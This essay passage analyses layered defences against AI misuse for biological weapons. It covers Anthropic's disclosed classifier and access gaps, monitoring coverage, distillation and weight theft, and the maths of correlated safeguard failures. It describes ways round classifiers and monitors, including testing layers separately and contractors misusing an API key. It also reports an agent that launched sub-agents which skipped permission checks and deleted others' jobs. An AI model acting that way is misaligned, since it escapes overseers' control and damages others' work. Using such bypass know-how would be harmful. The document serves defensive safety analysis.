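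In practice, the 1% figure for unguarded routes is the hard one to estimate. Testers can attack the public interface thousands of times and count their successes. But the figure for unguarded routes has to include those the developer has forgotten or wrongly believes it has covered, like the one Anthropic had for eleven months, and nobody can sample those.

### The contractor traffic

AI developers pay many people to talk to their models and rate the answers, then use the results in training. Anthropic hires these people through outside vendors. In May 2025, the company released its first model with classifiers that block help with biological weapons, but until April 2026 those classifiers did not run on any traffic from its human feedback platforms. Anthropic disclosed the gap on August 14, 2026, in its August *Risk Report* (2026).

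The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that roughly 50,000 people had this access and generated around 133 million exchanges, an average of about 2,660 each. The vast majority could hold open-ended conversations with the models, not just rate a fixed set of answers. Vendors vetted these people, and Anthropic admits that many of the vendors could not have screened out even the less capable attackers in its scenarios.

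The cause was a single flag that Anthropic intended only for internal use. It switched off both the blocking and the record of what the classifiers would have flagged. No alert reached a reviewer, and anyone looking for misuse later had to search the raw transcripts.

Anthropic's layers in that period included both classifiers and log review, which a reader could reasonably have counted as two. On this route, whatever turned off one also turned off the other. This is a common-cause failure, in which one event or weakness defeats several layers at once. That left the vendors' vetting and, at best, refusal training. The vetting gave little protection either. Anthropic writes in a footnote that before April 2026 an attacker could probably have gotten a job at one of its vendors, and that a role in red-teaming would have been enough.

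The length of the gap is as troubling as its size. Anthropic's case for ASL-3 depends on attackers repeatedly losing access partway through their work. An attacker working for a vendor would have had uninterrupted access for long enough to finish, without having to jailbreak the classifiers.

### What the later review can establish

After discovering the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 read every human turn from the period and flag harmful biological content. According to The Next Web, the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams, who use the same infrastructure, produced 757 of them, and another 378 came from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations had potential for both harmless and harmful use. Anthropic concluded that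 the gap was very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

The review was a serious effort, and it makes it unlikely that widespread, undisguised misuse occurred. It is weaker evidence that no careful individual misused the model. Anthropic's conclusion depends on how often Sonnet 5 misses misuse when it reads old transcripts, and the published accounts give no figure for this. Someone who disguised a harmful project as ordinary research might have escaped the later review for the same reason they might escape a classifier.

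The treatment of the red-teaming transcripts is a bigger weakness. By subtraction, 378 of the flagged transcripts came from red-teaming, and staff read 30. Anthropic says in a footnote that an attacker could have gotten in by working as a red-teamer. If the 30 came from those 378, and ten of the 378 came from an attacker, the sample had about a 57% chance of including at least one of the ten. Staff might not have recognized it anyway, since a malicious red-teamer would ask for much the same things as an honest one.

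Short conversations don't rule out misuse either, because an attacker can split a long project across many of them. Contractors had thousands of exchanges each on average, so many had the opportunity. Anthropic's conclusion that actual harm is very unlikely still seems right, mostly because few people attempt such weapons and fewer would look for a job at a data vendor first. These reasons suggest that nobody used the route, but they don't show that it was safe.

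The Next Web reports that Anthropic now thinks it is more likely to have other unknown gaps of this kind. Anthropic also raised its February risk rating because the February report had not considered the human feedback platforms as a source of risk. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator thezvi agrees that the main worry is the likelihood of other such mistakes. If someone had gotten past the classifiers, thezvi thinks there is a good chance they went around them rather than through them with a jailbreak.

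Jailbreak tests, the usual evidence about safeguards, can miss such a gap. Between May 2025 and April 2026, the safeguards could have passed every jailbreak test on the public interface while no classifiers were running for 50,000 people. Finding the gap required someone to check which traffic the classifiers were running on, which a red-teamer with an ordinary account can't do. Anthropic says it published the failure partly so that other developers would look for the same one. The Next Web notes that no rival has disclosed anything comparable about its own safeguards, so outsiders can't tell whether the others are better protected or have disclosed less.

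### Contractors with access to Mythos Preview

Anthropic learned of a second failure on the same platforms from an outside tip in April 2026. A few contractors at data-labeling vendors had exploited a flaw in a data collection platform to obtain an API key, a credential that lets software use a model directly. They used the key to run models outside their assigned work.

One of these was Claude Mythos Preview, then among Anthropic's most capable models, which the company had held back from general release. The access path was open for several weeks, and Mythos Preview was available on it for roughly two of those weeks, with no blocking by biology classifiers. Anthropic contained the access within 90 minutes of learning about it and closed the path the same day. Nobody took model weights or reached customer data. According to ai.rud.is, the access ran through the vendor environment, not Anthropic's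 normal production interface.

This incident was much smaller than the classifier gap, but worse in one way. In the classifier gap, the contractors were using models that Anthropic had assigned to them. Here the access controls also failed, and they were the main reason the public could not use this model. Anthropic's quick response counts in its favor, but those 90 minutes are counted from the tip, and the published accounts don't suggest that its own monitoring had noticed anything in the preceding weeks.

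Anthropic reviewed the logs and considers the risk low. thezvi also thinks it unlikely that anyone used the access for biological weapons, but is far more worried that the contractors could have collected outputs to train a copy of the model. One route to the capability can therefore lead to a second, such as a copied model, which may stay open long after the developer has closed the first.

### Employees and outside testers

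Anthropic's employees have some of the broadest access. The company's February report assesses a version of Claude Opus 4.6 with reduced refusals, so even refusal training isn't uniform inside the company.

The main check on internal use is offline monitoring, in which Claude models read stored traffic and pass the most worrying cases to researchers. The researchers review about 50 cases a week by hand. ai.rud.is reports that one monitor reads every answer with extended reasoning from the most common agent tools. Another, which reads both prompts and answers, covers 25% of potentially impactful actions from common coding tools, 0.2% of other internal traffic that shows signs of tool use, and, inconsistently, about 0.02% of everything else.

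If a monitor reads a random 0.2% of requests, a person who makes 100 harmful requests has about an 18% chance of having at least one read. If it reads 25%, a person who makes only ten has about a 94% chance. Anthropic's monitors overlap, so these figures don't describe the whole system, but they show that "monitored" can mean very different amounts of protection.

A more basic problem is that Anthropic built this monitoring mainly to catch models that misbehave on their own, not people who misuse them. According to thezvi's summary, the behaviors it is meant to detect include severe violations of the user's intent, deception of the user, sabotage of the task, and attempts by a model to avoid being observed. A model that helps an employee work on a weapon is following the user's intent and deceiving nobody. The monitors might still flag such a conversation, but ordinary security measures against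 insiders are probably the more relevant layer here.

Monitoring also has gaps. In one case, an employee whose AI use Anthropic neither logged nor monitored gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Following outdated instructions, the agent started other agents that skipped permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of other jobs, which alerted staff. Anthropic thinks the agent made an honest mistake but can't confirm it without a monitoring record. The employee wasn't deliberately misusing the agent, but someone who was doing so on the same cluster would have left just as little for monitors to find and might have avoided deleting anything.

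Anthropic has since extended its offline monitoring to most other internal use of frontier models as agents, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, from the end of August. It is also building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections.

The same post also describes outside organizations that test unreleased models with reduced cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic has asked all of them to commit to a set of best practices. The testers need this access to see what a model can do without its safeguards, but the access also makes them a route to the capability. Much of the protection during such a test depends on the tester's own security.

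### Copies trained on a model's outputs

A rival or criminal can approximate a model without access to its weights by asking it a great many questions and training another model to imitate the answers, a process called distillation. The copy runs on the copier's own machines, so the original developer's classifiers, logs and account bans matter only while the copier is collecting answers.

Anthropic's main worry about distillation attacks is that a copy might have the original model's dangerous capabilities without its safeguards. The company counts an attack as successful if the attacker obtains roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and training on them produces a real improvement on agent tasks in areas it considers high-risk, namely coding, offensive cybersecurity and biology.

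Its defenses make the transcripts less useful as training material. Since Claude Opus 4, users have by default seen a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the full text. Fable 5 also protects the short passages an agent writes between tool uses, which contain clues about how it reasons. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, rewrites most of these passages as shorter paraphrases before anyone outside sees them.

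To test the defenses, Anthropic trained base models on transcripts from its own products and measured how much the models improved. ai.rud.is reports that the defenses clearly reduced the improvement in coding and cybersecurity, but the results for biology were mixed. Anthropic describes the defenses as "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to bypass them. As of mid-July they applied only to Fable 5, and a bug had limited the newer defense on part of the service for a few days after launch.

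The measure that Anthropic designed for this route is therefore least convincing for biological weapons, the area that matters most. The ordinary classifiers probably help more. If they block an answer about dangerous biology, the copier can't collect it, and the copy has to learn the subject from another source. That benefit disappears wherever the classifiers are off, so exempted accounts and unguarded contractor traffic are especially valuable to someone building a copy, because they can supply answers that the public interface blocks.

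A distilled copy is usually imperfect, and 10,000 transcripts can't contain everything a frontier model knows, so distilling a model seems less dangerous than stealing it. But distillation is much easier to attempt because the copier needs only accounts and time, and a copy can be useful even if the original isn't today's best model.

### After someone steals the weights

Classifiers, logs and account checks run on the developer's servers, so they don't cover a copy of the weights on another machine. Anthropic can often adjust its classifiers within days of learning about a new jailbreak, but it can't apply the change to a stolen copy or get the copy back. Anthropic gives this as its reason for protecting the weights. A thief would have the persistent, unrestricted access that Anthropic's weapons scenarios require.

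A stolen model keeps its refusal training, but suppressing that training, as Arditi and colleagues did, requires only access to the model's internals, which any thief would have. On this route, refusal training should count as a delay for people without technical skill and as almost no protection against anyone capable of the theft. Dangerous knowledge is inaccessible to a thief only if the weights truly lack it.

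The thief still needs enough specialized hardware to run a frontier model, which is a real obstacle for an individual but a small one for a government or a large company. The hardware requirement also matters less if the thief sells the weights or posts them online, because others who have the hardware can then get them.

Anthropic's compliance framework reflects this difference between theft and ordinary misuse. Under it, Anthropic treats unauthorized copying of a covered model's weights as a critical safety incident, whether or not any harm has followed. Classifiers don't reduce the chance of theft, so all of it counts toward the total chance that someone reaches the capability.

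### Which thieves ASL-3 covers

The ASL-3 security standard requires Anthropic to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". How demanding this is depends largely on which attackers it covers. Anthropic includes activist hackers, criminal groups, terrorist organizations, corporate spies, and state-sponsored campaigns that use broad methods and don't single out Anthropic.

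The ASL-3 standard doesn't cover state programs that target the company specifically, or the roughly ten non-state groups with comparable resources that can develop new attacks using previously unknown flaws. It does cover "basic" insiders, who have no access to the systems that process weights and can't request it, but not "sophisticated" insiders, who already have that access or can request it.

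In May 2025, Anthropic justified these exclusions on the grounds that the model would not meaningfully increase the excluded groups' ability to do harm. This is plausible for a state with its own weapons scientists. It is less convincing for insiders, because the standard classes them by their access to weights, and an engineer with access may know no more biology than anyone else. The reasoning also depends on the thief being the one who uses the weights. A state might lose control of its stolen copy or share it with a group that could never have stolen it, and the model might greatly increase that group's ability to do harm.

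The exclusions have become harder to defend as the models have improved. Anthropic judges that a determined and highly sophisticated state actor, the kind of attacker the standard excludes, would have a significant chance of reaching Mythos 5's unsafeguarded biological capabilities. thezvi objects that Anthropic still takes only ASL-3 precautions even though its strongest internal model is now more capable than Mythos 5. Anthropic in effect replies that no frontier developer, itself included, can currently keep out the most capable states. Its policy also calls for ambitious research projects on security against the world's best-resourced attackers, and it plans to complete those projects before its models can automate much of AI research.

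RAND, an American research organization, provides a scale for comparing such claims. Its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*, by Sella Nevo and colleagues, defines five security levels by the attackers that a developer could probably stop:

| RAND level | Attackers the developer could probably stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Cybercrime groups and insiders |
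| 4 | Routine operations by the leading state hacking organizations |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

Based only on the attackers it names, ASL-3 falls a little short of the third level because it excludes the insiders with the most access. A developer can use the scale to specify which thieves its weight security protects against. For attackers at the fourth and fifth levels, the accurate entry in the table of routes is that this layer might slow them down.

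### How weight security works

Anthropic added more than 100 security controls for ASL-3. The most distinctive one limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the model's weights. Because the weights are such a large file, copying them under this limit takes a long time and looks unusual. As a made-up example, if the weights took up one terabyte and only 10 gigabytes could leave unnoticed each day, a thief would need 100 days. In May 2025 Anthropic called its limits preliminary and said it expected to lower them over time. The protection depends on how low the limits are, and Anthropic hasn't published them.

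Another control requires a second person to approve any employee's access to the weights. The employee must use a physical security key and give a reason, and the permission soon expires. Taking over one employee's account therefore shouldn't be enough to reach the weights. Anthropic also allows only approved software to run on its devices and requires extra review for changes to sensitive code.

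The August report lists ten such controls. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic redacted caveats on six of them and did not identify which six. The secrecy is sensible, since a published list of weak points would help thieves, but it also prevents outsiders from telling how many of the controls work as described.

Anthropic expects weight security to become harder because it keeps adding computing capacity from providers whose security varies, and because better AI models may help attackers faster than they help defenders. It also says that its stricter checks on customers, longer data retention and defenses against distillation make stealing the weights more attractive, since they make it harder to use a model without safeguards in other ways. In the invented example, a new classifier on the public interface cut the total from 1.10% to 1.01%, assuming the theft route stayed at 1%. If the classifier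 leads even a few capable attackers to try theft instead, that 1% will rise, and the total could end up higher than before.

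## Combining miss rates: independence, correlation and shared causes

Chances of failure add up across routes. On a single route, an attacker has to get past every layer, so the usual calculation multiplies the layers' miss rates. If one layer misses 10% of harmful requests and the next misses 10% of what reaches it, 1% get past both. Few people who recommend layers do even this calculation. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) complains that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth".

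Multiplying the layers' miss rates gives the correct combined rate only if the layers fail independently. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. If all ten fail in exactly the same conditions, they fail together 10% of the time, and nine of them add no protection. Real stacks fall somewhere between these extremes.

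### The joint miss rate of two layers

Suppose layers A and B, with miss rates p₁ and p₂, check the same harmful requests. Each layer gets a 1 for every request it misses and a 0 for every request it catches. The correlation between A's and B's values, ρ, is 0 if A's misses don't predict B's, and 1 if the two layers miss exactly the same requests.

By definition, ρ is the joint miss rate minus p₁p₂, divided by the standard deviations of the two columns multiplied together. The standard deviation of a column of ones and zeros is √(p(1 − p)). Rearranging gives the formula that Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, use for a pair of safeguards:

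joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The term p₁p₂ is the ordinary product, and the rest corrects it for overlap. When both layers miss 10%, the square root equals 0.09, so the joint miss rate is 0.01 + 0.09ρ:

| Correlation | Joint miss rate | Share of A's misses that B catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 90% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 72% |
| 0.4 | 4.6% | 54% |
| 0.7 | 7.3% | 27% |
| 1 | 10.0% | 0% |

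At a correlation of 0.4, nearly five times as many requests get through as under independence. Layer B still cuts the misses from 10% to 4.6%. A correlated layer adds protection as long as it catches anything the other layer misses.

The right-hand column is the one to use when deciding whether to add a layer, because B's miss rate over all requests mostly reflects requests that A would have stopped anyway. At a correlation of 0.4, B catches only 54% of A's misses, although it catches 90% of harmful requests when tested alone. A layer that misses 30% when tested alone, but whose misses are independent of A's, would be a better addition because it would catch 70% of A's misses.

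Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, found a real case of this among filters that check the actions of AI agents. Extra rules cut one filter's own misses by 20%, but the filter caught nothing relevant that the three AI judges running alongside it had missed.

Two layers with very different miss rates can't reach a correlation of 1, so one may miss everything the other misses even when their correlation is low. If A misses 1% and B misses 20%, the highest possible correlation is about 0.2, and at that point B catches none of A's misses. Alotaibi and Ahmed also point out that the formula describes layers that check the same input side by side, whereas a real stack runs them in sequence, and one layer may change what the next one receives.

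With three layers, correlations between pairs no longer determine the joint miss rate. If each layer misses 10% and each pair jointly misses 4.6%, the share that gets past all three could be anything from 0% to 4.6%. Without a measurement of the whole stack, the only safe statement is that the joint miss rate is never higher than the best layer's miss rate. *SAGE* (Eslamimehr, 2026) proves this bound for any degree of dependence.

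### Some requests are hard for every layer

Layers can fail together even if they have no component in common. Suppose 90% of the harmful requests in a test are easy to recognize, and each layer misses 4% of them. The other 10% are ambiguous, and each layer misses 64% of those. Each layer then misses 10% overall. Even if the layers are independent within each group, their joint miss rate is

0.9 × 0.04² + 0.1 × 0.64² = 0.0424, or 4.2%.

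This is more than four times the 1% that multiplication predicts, and it corresponds to a correlation of 0.36. When A misses a request, the request was probably a hard one, so B is more likely to miss it too.

Software engineers faced the same problem in the 1980s. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, the versions run side by side, and a majority vote decides the output. When engineers calculated the reliability of these systems, they assumed that programs written separately would fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) is the best-known test of that assumption.

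Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides whether radar signals justify launching an anti-missile interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 acceptance tests before running on a million random cases. Six versions never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 cases, including two cases where eight failed. The paper's formula for independent failures predicts only about 126 cases with multiple failures.

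The students had not copied each other. Versions from the two universities often failed on the same case because the students had found the same parts of the problem difficult. Four of them, for example, compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results in borderline cases when a computer rounds its numbers. Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the study, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused them of making inaccurate statements about it. The original paper covers one fairly small program and concludes only that redundancy may help less than theory predicts.

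A mathematical explanation already existed. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, defined the difficulty of an input as the proportion of all possible programmers whose program would fail on it. For two programs chosen at random from that population,

joint failure rate = (average difficulty)² + variance of difficulty.

The variance measures how much difficulty differs from one input to another. It can't be negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard, so in practice even programs written by teams that never spoke to each other will tend to fail together. The same formula applies to the safeguards in the example above, with an average of 0.1 and a variance of 0.0324.

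Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, illustrate the model with an invented example in which a single program fails on 0.58% of inputs. If two such programs failed independently, both would fail on 0.00336% of inputs. The model gives 0.37%, about 110 times as much. Adding the second program still removes more than a third of the failures, a useful reduction but far smaller than independence would give.

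Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, offered a partial way out. If the teams have to use different methods, each method has its own pattern of difficulty, and the variance in the formula becomes a covariance, which measures whether the two patterns rise and fall together. A covariance can be negative. Suppose the 10% of requests that are hard for layer B are all easy for layer A, and the reverse. The miss rates of 4% and 64% are the same as before, but the joint miss rate is now

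0.1 × 0.64 × 0.04 + 0.1 × 0.04 × 0.64 + 0.8 × 0.04² = 0.0064, or 0.64%.

This is better than independence, and it supports choosing layers that rely on different evidence, such as a classifier that reads the conversation and a check on the customer's employer. But Littlewood and colleagues saw no way to justify assuming a negative correlation in a real system, and concluded that developers have to measure the dependence. They also warned that a very different method may simply be worse. An independent layer that misses 60% of harmful requests catches only 40% of A's misses, fewer than the correlated layer B caught.

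Measuring dependence between layers takes more tests as failure rates fall, which helps explain why multiplying the rates is so tempting. According to Littlewood and colleagues, showing with 99% confidence that a system fails on at most one input in 1,000 takes about 4,600 tests without a failure. Two layers could each pass that test, and a developer could multiply the results to get one in a million. Confirming that combined rate directly would take about 4.6 million tests. Butler and Finelli argue in a NASA paper, *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, that at extremely low failure rates no experiment can justify assuming independence.

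Because some requests are harder to catch than others, every miss rate also depends on the mix of requests in the test. An attacker who learns which requests are hard to catch will send only those. In the example where the same requests are hard for both layers, 41% of the hard requests get past both, compared with 4.2% of all requests in the test.

### Layers that share data or signals

Layers also miss the same requests because developers build them from the same parts. Eslamimehr says layers may share training data, base models, policy categories and infrastructure, and calls independence "an engineering aspiration, not a default fact". *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI models that write and test software, adds the training procedure, the vendor's evaluation practices and the surrounding tools. Buying the second layer from another company removes only some of this overlap,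 since vendors typically train their models on much the same text.

Classifiers trained on the examples that Anthropic generated from its ASL-3 constitution may all have the same gap wherever the constitution leaves something out, and adding another such classifier would help little there. Even layers with no training data in common often work on the same underlying model, as Alotaibi and Ahmed note of safeguards such as probes and filters. An input that pushes the model into unusual behavior may therefore disrupt several of them at once.

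These overlaps are easier to fix than differences in difficulty, since a developer can retrain a layer on different data or have it read a different signal. Using methods that look different is not enough to show that the overlap is gone. *CivicShield* (2026) proposes a seven-layer design for protecting government chatbots. It predicts low overlap because the design draws on five fields, including aviation safety and cryptography, but acknowledges that three of the layers all interpret the meaning of the conversation and may fail together. It models this overlap with a heuristic formula whose correlation factor runs from 0 (full independence) to 1 (complete correlation). The result depends on the value chosen for that factor, so a developer who uses such a formula still has to measure the correlation.

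### One event that disables several layers

A common-cause failure doesn't depend on the request. Examples include a server outage, a stolen administrator password, and a setting like the flag that turned off both Anthropic's classifiers and their records on contractor traffic. Reliability engineers often describe such failures with the beta factor, β, the share of a component's failures that come from a cause it shares with the others.

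Take three layers that each miss 10% of harmful requests, and suppose β is 5%. The shared cause accounts for 5% of 10%, or 0.5% of requests, and all three layers miss those together. Each layer separately misses a further 9.5%. The joint miss rate is then about

0.005 + 0.095³ = 0.00586, or roughly 0.6%.

If the layers were independent, it would be 0.1%. Adding more layers widens the gap:

| Layers, each missing 10% | Joint miss rate if independent | Joint miss rate if 5% of misses are shared |
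|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.4% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 0.59% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 0.51% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 0.50% |

The right-hand column never falls below 0.5%, however many layers the developer adds. Eslamimehr proves more generally that if an event that can defeat every layer has probability γ, and the layers are otherwise independent, the joint miss rate is at most γ plus (1 − γ) times the product of the separate miss rates. To show that the stack meets a target below γ, a developer has to make the shared event rarer, because adding or improving layers can't bring this bound below γ.

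Nobody has a well-founded value of β for AI safeguards. IEC 61508, an international safety standard for electronic control systems, gives β values of 0.5% to 5% for programmable electronics and 1% to 10% for field equipment, according to exida's *The importance of considering common cause with redundant systems*. With β between 0.5% and 10%, the three-layer stack would miss between 0.15% and 1.1%. The true β for safeguards could easily be higher, because the standard's ranges describe industrial equipment, which nobody is searching for a weakness that its parts share.

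The beta factor is also an average, so it doesn't show how shared failures are spread over time. A shared miss rate of 0.5% could mean that one request in 200 gets past every layer on any given day. It could also mean that all the layers are down for about two days a year and have no shared failures the rest of the time. The second case is much better for someone who needs a long run of answers, provided they notice the outage.

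### Counting layers by what they achieve together

Yang turns a joint miss rate back into a number of layers. The "multiplication-equivalent" count is how many independent layers, each with the stack's typical miss rate, would produce the joint miss rate that the stack actually has:

equivalent layers = ln(joint miss rate) ÷ ln(g)

Here ln is the natural logarithm and g is the geometric mean of the separate miss rates. For two layers, g is the square root of the product of their miss rates. Two layers that each miss 10% and jointly miss 1% count as two layers. If the correlation between them is 0.4, their joint miss rate rises to 4.6% and they count as 1.34. The three layers with a 5% beta factor count as 2.2, and adding more layers of the same kind cannot raise the count above about 2.3.

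Two layers whose misses overlap completely can still count as more than one. The lowest possible count, which Yang calls the floor, is ln(lowest separate miss rate) ÷ ln(g). It equals 1 if all the layers have the same miss rate and rises as their miss rates move apart. For a layer that misses 1% and another that misses 20%, the floor is 1.48, so a count of 1.5 would mean almost total overlap. Yang therefore reports the floor next to every count. In his tests, the counts for pairs of AI judges were much closer to the floor than to two.

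The count measures how independent the layers are, so a high count can accompany a high joint miss rate. Three independent layers that each miss half of all harmful requests have a count of 3 but let through 12.5% of those requests. Two layers that each miss 1% and jointly miss 0.5% have a count of only 1.15 but are far more protective. A developer who reports the count should also report the joint miss rate.

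### Attackers who try again

A miss rate describes one request, but a refused attacker can usually send another. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) gives the chance of at least one success in N tries against n independent layers with miss rate p:

1 − (1 − pⁿ)ᴺ

If two independent layers each miss 10% of attempts, a hundred tries have a 63% chance of at least one success. If the layers are correlated and their joint miss rate is 4.6%, the chance is 99%. Both figures apply only when each try is independent of the others, as when someone keeps guessing without learning anything.

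An adaptive attacker does learn. With two independent layers at 10%, someone who has to beat both in a single guess needs 1 ÷ 0.01 = 100 tries on average. Now suppose the attacker can test the layers separately. Getting past A takes 10 tries on average, and getting past B takes another 10, for a total of about 20. The effort required from each layer now adds where it used to multiply:

| Independent layers, each missing 10% | Average tries if all must fail in one guess | Average tries if the attacker can test them separately |
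|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 100 | 20 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 30 |

The shortcut works only if the attacker can tell which layer stopped a request, and if whatever got past A still works after the changes needed to get past B. The second condition often fails. Alotaibi and Ahmed explain that far fewer inputs can get past every layer at once than tests of each layer alone would suggest, so an attacker could need well over 20 tries, or even more than 100. But they also cite 2026 work by McKenzie and colleagues, who defeated a pipeline of safeguards by breaking its stages in sequence. Multiplying miss rates is therefore not a safe way to estimate the effort a determined attacker needs, even when the layers' misses on a fixed set of requests are uncorrelated.

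Developers can make it harder for attackers to test each layer separately by giving the same response whichever layer blocks a request, although honest users then learn less about why they were refused. Developers can also limit the number of tries by banning accounts. If each try has a 5% chance of leading to a ban, an attacker who needs 20 tries has a 36% chance of finishing without being banned, while one who needs 100 has a 0.6% chance. Bans therefore protect much less when an attacker can work on one layer at a time, because the attacker needs fewer tries.

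### The price of each layer

A harmful request has to get past every layer, but any single layer can block a harmless one. If three layers each wrongly block 2% of harmless requests, and do so independently, the total is

1 − (1 − 0.02)³ = 0.0588, or 5.9%.

A fourth such layer raises the total to 7.8%. In the example with a 5% beta factor, the fourth layer reduces the joint miss rate only from 0.59% to 0.51%. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026), which models network defenses where any layer can raise an alarm, describes the same diminishing returns, because each new layer can catch only what the earlier ones missed. The number of false refusals each new layer adds doesn't shrink nearly as fast.

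The combined false-refusal rate is lower when the layers' mistakes overlap. If all the layers wrongly block the same harmless requests, the combined rate stays at 2%. But a developer can't count on that, and testing the layers one at a time may give the wrong total here too. Alotaibi and Ahmed calculated a false-refusal rate of 60% for their seven-safeguard stack from the separate results, then measured 83% when the safeguards ran together. Both rates are far higher than any commercial service would tolerate, so the gap between them is more informative than the rates themselves.

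Users tolerate only a limited number of false refusals, so adding a layer may force the developer to loosen the existing ones. Suppose a single strict layer misses 10% of harmful requests and wrongly blocks 2% of harmless ones. The developer replaces it with two looser layers that each miss 15% and wrongly block 1%, which keeps total false refusals at about 2%. If the two layers' misses are independent, the joint miss rate is 2.3%. At a correlation of 0.4, it is 7.4%, a small improvement for adding a second layer. At a correlation of 0.7, it is 11.2%, which is worse than the single strict layer.

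Adding a layer that sends flagged conversations to human reviewers can also make the older layers less effective, because reviewers can read only so many conversations. Suppose they can read 1,000 a day and catch 90% of the misuse among them. If a new layer doubles the daily flags to 2,000, nearly all of them false, and the reviewers read a random half, they will catch only 45% of the misuse that the older layers flag.

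## Measuring whether layers fail on the same requests

The formulas for joint miss rates need a correlation, which a developer can get only by measuring it. Alotaibi and Ahmed note that researchers routinely recommend stacking safeguards but had not measured the overlap between any pair. Three studies from August, September and October 2026 began to measure it. None tested a frontier developer's own safeguards, so their numbers don't carry over to any particular product. They are more useful as lessons in method, because each shows a way that an ordinary test gives the wrong answer.

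### Catching what the model already refuses

A classifier adds protection only when it catches a request that the model would otherwise answer. But developers tend to test classifiers on harmful requests without checking which ones the model would have refused on its own. A September 2026 study checked this for seven classifiers.

The researchers took 647 harmful requests from three public test sets and prepared three versions of each, which asked for the same thing but differed in how explicitly they stated the harmful aim. Two people checked 100 of these trios and judged that the aim had stayed the same in at least 97. The researchers then sent every version eight times to Gemma 4, an open model from Google with 31 billion weights, and counted a version as answered if at least one reply gave harmful help. Gemma answered 12 of the most explicit versions, 71 of the middle ones and 340 of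 the least explicit.

Four of the classifiers are separate language models that read the request. The other three read Gemma's internal activity while it processes the request. The researchers set each classifier's threshold so that it flagged 1% of 10,000 ordinary messages from real chatbot users. Those flags are false alarms, which become false refusals if the classifier blocks the messages it flags.

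On the least explicit versions, where Gemma answered about half the requests, every classifier caught a larger share of the requests Gemma refused than of those it answered. The counts for the four that read text were:

| Classifier | Caught among the 307 requests Gemma refused | Caught among the 340 it answered | Ratio of the two shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 81 (26%) | 14 (4%) | 6.4 |
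| Qwen3Guard | 168 (55%) | 89 (26%) | 2.1 |
| WildGuard | 193 (63%) | 158 (46%) | 1.4 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 192 (63%) | 188 (55%) | 1.1 |

For the three classifiers that read internal activity, the ratio was between 2.8 and 3.2. These results did not show up in a common summary score, on which most of the seven scored above 0.85 (0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect).

Llama Guard 3 caught 95 of the 647 requests, but Gemma refused 81 of those anyway, so the classifier stopped only 14 more. Together, the two layers stopped 321 requests. A developer who adds the classifier's 95 catches to the 307 requests stopped by refusal training would get 402, because that sum counts 81 requests twice.

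Multiplying the miss rates reduces the error in the estimate but doesn't remove it. Gemma answered 53% of the requests and Llama Guard 3 missed 85%, so about 290 requests would get past both if their failures were independent. The actual count was 326. For Qwen3Guard, the predicted count was 205 and the actual count was 251.

The researchers sorted the requests into eight categories of harm and pooled the four text classifiers. The ratio stayed above 1 in every category, ranging from 1.13 to 1.88, and was 1.84 for violence and weapons. This weakens the objection that Gemma answers the milder requests while the classifiers rightly concentrate on the severe ones, but doesn't rule it out, because severity can still vary within a category.

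A further experiment is better evidence that the wording itself matters. The researchers found the direction in which Qwen3Guard's internal activity moves as a request becomes more explicit, then pushed the activity in that direction without changing the text. A push half the size of the typical difference between the least and most explicit versions raised the share of answered requests that Qwen3Guard flagged from 26% to 91%. Random pushes of the same size changed almost nothing. The researchers tried this on only one classifier, and they say the result is consistent with their explanation but doesn't prove it.

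Their explanation is that the model and the classifiers both treat explicit wording as a sign of harm. If so, refusal training and a classifier can share a weakness even though different companies built them. The pattern was weaker on a second model, Qwen3-32B, where the ratios for the four text classifiers ranged from 1.0 to 3.4. Even gpt-oss-safeguard, whose ratio rounds to 1.0, caught a slightly larger share of the refused requests than of the answered ones.

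The study offers only indirect evidence about biological weapons. The AI model that wrote the different versions refused 29 of the original requests, most of them biological, so the researchers had to drop them. They also tested only single requests in English, and only openly available, general-purpose classifiers. A classifier built for one narrow subject might depend less on explicit wording, but a developer would have to test that.

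### Holding false alarms fixed

The most important requests in the September study are the 344 that Gemma refused in their most explicit form but answered in a less explicit one. Llama Guard 3 let 321 of them through, and the best of the seven classifiers, gpt-oss-safeguard, let 153 through. When the researchers combined all seven and limited false alarms to 1% of ordinary messages, the combination let 184 through, more than gpt-oss-safeguard did alone.

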